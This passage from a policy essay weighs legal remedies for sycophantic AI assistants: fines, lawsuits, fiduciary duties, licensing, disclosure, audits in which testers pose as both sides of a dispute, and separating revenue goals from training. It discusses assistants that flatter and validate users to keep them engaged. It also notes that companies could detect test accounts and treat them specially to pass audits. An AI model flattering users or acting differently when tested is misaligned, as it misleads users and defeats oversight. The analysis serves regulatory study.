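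Cases like these can lead to much larger sanctions. According to the same report, states won $942 million from Meta with similar consumer-protection claims, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. If the company with ten million users expected a 5% annual chance of losing such a case, a sanction of more than $1 billion would outweigh its $50 million gain. A company with a billion users would gain $5 billion on the same assumptions, so even an $18 billion sanction would deter it only if it expected an annual chance of losing above 28%.

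Consumer-protection law is mainly about what a company tells its customers, as the title of the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* shows. Nobody has sold Mark anything or told him that ChatGPT is safe. A public nuisance claim fits his case better because it concerns harm to the community. KSBY News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general used the phrase in a November 2026 suit against OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. That suit is very different from a case about family advice, but it gives a court a chance to decide whether public nuisance applies to AI at all.

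Unlike most fines, private suits can compensate people. But suits deter sycophancy poorly because users seldom notice the breach or lose much by it. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the same problem with disloyal agents. Awards of lawyers' fees and fixed damages can make a small loss worth suing over, but they don't help users notice it. People who do sue tend to have suffered dramatic harm. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, for example, concerns a man who alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health.

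Legislators can make private suits easier to win. S9051, a New York bill on chatbots for minors, would have courts presume that an unsafe feature contributed to a user's injury unless the company disproves it. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes that companies would then have considerably more to lose. A similar presumption would help Mark, who would otherwise struggle to show that an agreeable reply caused the rift, but S9051 gives it only to harmed users. According to the same firm, S7263, New York's bill on unlicensed advice, would let people sue whoever runs the chatbot but exempts developers that license their chatbots to others. That exemption leaves another gap, because the developer's training may have caused the problem.

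Loss of permission to operate is the heaviest sanction, and its cost grows with the company. If ten million users each pay $20 a month, closing the service for a year costs $2.4 billion in revenue, enough to outweigh the $50 million gain if the chance of closure is just over 2%. But regulators would hesitate to close a service that millions of people rely on at work because it validates them too readily when they talk about their relatives, since closure would punish the users as well. If nobody expects the regulator to carry out the threat, p is near zero.

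The threat to withdraw one version is more credible than the threat of closure, because a regulator might actually carry it out. In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. PYMNTS reports that the attorneys general wanted companies to recall products if the companies could not stem dangerous outputs of this kind. A recall is a weak punishment because it costs the company less than a closure, especially if an older version is ready to replace the faulty one, but it stops the harm quickly.

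### Evidence from financial advice

Fiduciary duties have improved advice in at least one market. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) studies sales of deferred annuities, savings contracts that can provide an income later in life. American states differ in whether their common law imposes a fiduciary duty on advisers who sell these annuities. The paper uses these differences and records of individual sales to estimate the duty's effect.

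The fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point, which on $100,000 is $250 in the first year. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. The duty could reduce entry by adding paperwork, which drives out good and bad firms alike, or by making poor advice more expensive to give. Bhattacharya and colleagues found both effects. In their simulations, stricter versions of the duty kept improving the quality of advice.

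This is the best evidence that a duty of loyalty can work against a commercial incentive, but it comes from a market where quality is unusually easy to measure. An annuity has a price and a return, so a client who suspects bad advice can hire an expert to calculate the loss. Dana can't do that with advice about Mark. The fixed costs might also be a larger problem in AI, since OpenAI or Google could absorb them more easily than a small rival. And better returns for annuity buyers don't show how the duty affects people outside the relationship.

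### Evidence on licensing and disclosure

The evidence on licensing is weaker. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing went with higher quality in only two. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees, 2020) found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. The study compared American states and cities that introduced licensing at different times between 1900 and 1940.

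In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson studied an online platform where people hire tradespeople for home improvements. Customers paid attention to prices and reviews but hardly any to whether a tradesperson held a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, prices were higher and customers were no more satisfied.

Licensing may help most where many practitioners lack basic training and mistakes can do serious harm, as with early midwives. Some uses of AI in mental health could fit that description. Customer satisfaction would be a bad measure of whether licensing had improved an assistant, though it is a reasonable one for a plumber, because a flattering assistant would score well.

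Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made less accurate estimates. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount, or felt freer to mislead someone they had warned.

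Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) also found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

Some of this may not carry over to AI. Showing Dana a notice doesn't make a model feel licensed to mislead her, and she may not mind offending it. But she would still have to guess how much to discount what the assistant says. To work that out, she would need to know what it would have told Mark, and she sees only her own conversation.

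### Therapists paid by the session

Therapists also gain from pleasing clients. One who charges $150 a session and keeps a client for ten unnecessary sessions earns an extra $1,500, far more than the $5 in the example above. The threat of discipline does not obviously outweigh this gain. UKCP panels removed therapists from the register in six cases in 2025, about one for every 1,500 people on it. The risk is much greater for a therapist who has done something serious. But UKCP reserves removal for conduct such as sexual misconduct, dishonesty or persistent failure, so a therapist who is merely too agreeable is in little danger.

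Other things probably restrain therapists more than enforcement does. Their hours are limited, so a therapist with a waiting list loses no income when a client leaves. An assistant has no similar limit, since it can take on another user at almost no cost. Many therapists discuss their cases with a supervisor who has no stake in keeping the client. Psychologists must also end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it or isn't benefiting, and they learn early in training to see a client's dependence as a sign that something has gone wrong.

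### Testing the assistant from both sides

A regulator that can pose as a user does not have to wait for complaints. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar tested financial advisers this way in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), sending trained people to advisers in the Boston area to pose as clients with various portfolios. Advisers often went along with a client's mistaken ideas when doing so was profitable for the adviser, for instance by encouraging people to chase last year's best returns. They also steered clients with sensible, cheap portfolios towards funds with higher fees, and few real clients would have known enough to complain about either.

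With an assistant, the tester can also present the same dispute from each side, as in the ELEPHANT study. The tester doesn't need a complaint, confidential records or a finding about what happened.

Klem and Peters have shown that outsiders can do this at scale on the products the public uses. Their software opens the company's website, types in one side's account of a dispute and records the answer. They tested each of four assistants on both sides of 1,000 disputes, running every test three times in fresh conversations. The result was the same all three times in 91% of cases, so chance variation between replies is a fairly small problem.

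Such audits could lower the penalty needed to deter a company. Suppose a law set a maximum rate, and an annual audit caught an offending company 90% of the time. A penalty of about $56 million would then outweigh the $50 million gain, compared with $1 billion if the chance of being caught were 5%.

Test results depend heavily on how the tester writes. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it sounded like an expert's. An auditor who wrote like a lawyer might find nothing wrong with an assistant that flatters people who write like Dana.

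Using fresh conversations is also a limitation, because a user's history can make an assistant more agreeable. Jain and colleagues also distinguish open agreement from what they call perspective sycophancy, in which a reply adopts the user's viewpoint without endorsing it. A test that allows only one-word verdicts would miss this. A better audit would build up two accounts over several weeks, one with Dana's complaints and one with Mark's, and compare the messages the assistant drafts for each.

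Companies could also cheat. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. An AI company could likewise give suspected test accounts special treatment, so auditors would need new disputes, ordinary accounts and legal protection for testing without the company's permission. Klem and Peters warn that companies' defences against bots can interrupt such audits. Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, while Klem and Peters were still collecting data, and they had to set their software to select the older model for the remaining tests.

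It also matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The attorneys general asked AI companies for independent audits that regulators could review, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the regulator should also choose the auditor.

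### Reducing the gain

A law can also lower G, the gain from validation. If the gain in the example fell from $5 to $1 per user, a $10,000 penalty would deter validation at a detection rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2,000.

Lange proposes keeping people responsible for growth out of decisions about training. The attorneys general similarly asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", as quoted in California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. They also wanted each company to name the executives responsible, Fox Rothschild notes. That would give regulators someone to question.

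Wall Street has tried this kind of separation. In 2003, American regulators reached a settlement of about $1.4 billion with ten large investment banks, whose analysts had praised the shares of the banks' own clients. The banks had to separate their analysts from the bankers and stop linking analysts' pay to banking revenue. Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic recommendations became rarer, and that analysts whose banks had a business tie to a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to issue them. But those analysts remained reluctant to issue negative ones. A similar separation at an AI company might stop its assistant from telling Dana she is right but leave it hesitant to tell her she may be wrong.

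Separation would have to cover the data as well as the staff. A training team that never sees retention figures could still use thumbs-up ratings, which also reward agreement. Regulators would need access to internal records to check any of this, and a company can keep a decision out of those records by discussing it in person instead of writing a report.

Lawmakers could instead restrict engagement targets or advertising directly. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, list bills in California, Hawaii and New Mexico that would restrict manipulative engagement, and others that would stop companies from using what people type for advertising. Limits on advertising are easier to enforce because anyone can see an advertisement. They would remove one reason to prolong Dana's visits, but a company that relies on subscriptions would still want her to renew. A ban on engagement targets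 would reach further, but companies need some usage data to find faults and plan capacity, so a regulator would have to prove what the company used the data for.

### Why a company might act without being forced

AI companies have commercial reasons to reduce sycophancy. Obvious flattery embarrasses them, as OpenAI found in 2025, and a death or a lawsuit can do more damage than any fine. Business customers probably influence them more. A firm that uses an assistant to check contracts or computer code loses money if the assistant approves bad work to please the employee who wrote it. The firm can run its own tests before buying and switch suppliers if the results are poor.

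This pressure may not reach Dana. Business customers often connect to the model through the API, where three of the four assistants that Klem and Peters tested were less likely to clear both narrators. Whatever the cause of that difference, a company could sell a blunt product to businesses and a warmer one to consumers. A business that builds its own consumer app may also prefer the warmer version.

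How much a company loses by making its assistant less agreeable when its rivals don't depends on how many users leave. Suppose a company has ten million subscribers paying $240 a year, and 2% of them move to a rival after the change. The company loses $48 million a year, about the same as the gain from breach in the earlier example, and much of that money goes to the rival. Each company may therefore keep its assistant agreeable even if both would prefer that neither did.

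Anthropic has reduced sycophancy in its models, which shows that companies don't always reason this way. They may expect to lose fewer users than this, or care about more than revenue. Users may also come to value an assistant that has talked them out of sending a foolish message, though the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were too short to show whether they do.

Publishing audit results would help if people chose assistants by them. Some employers and parents might, but Dana might not, because the assistant that agrees with her already seems fair to her. A few users would take a high score for agreement as a recommendation. A rule that applies to every large assistant deals with the competitive problem more directly, since a user who dislikes a franker answer would find other assistants about as frank. Users could still download a model that agrees with them and run it at home, but most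 people probably wouldn't go to that trouble for validation.
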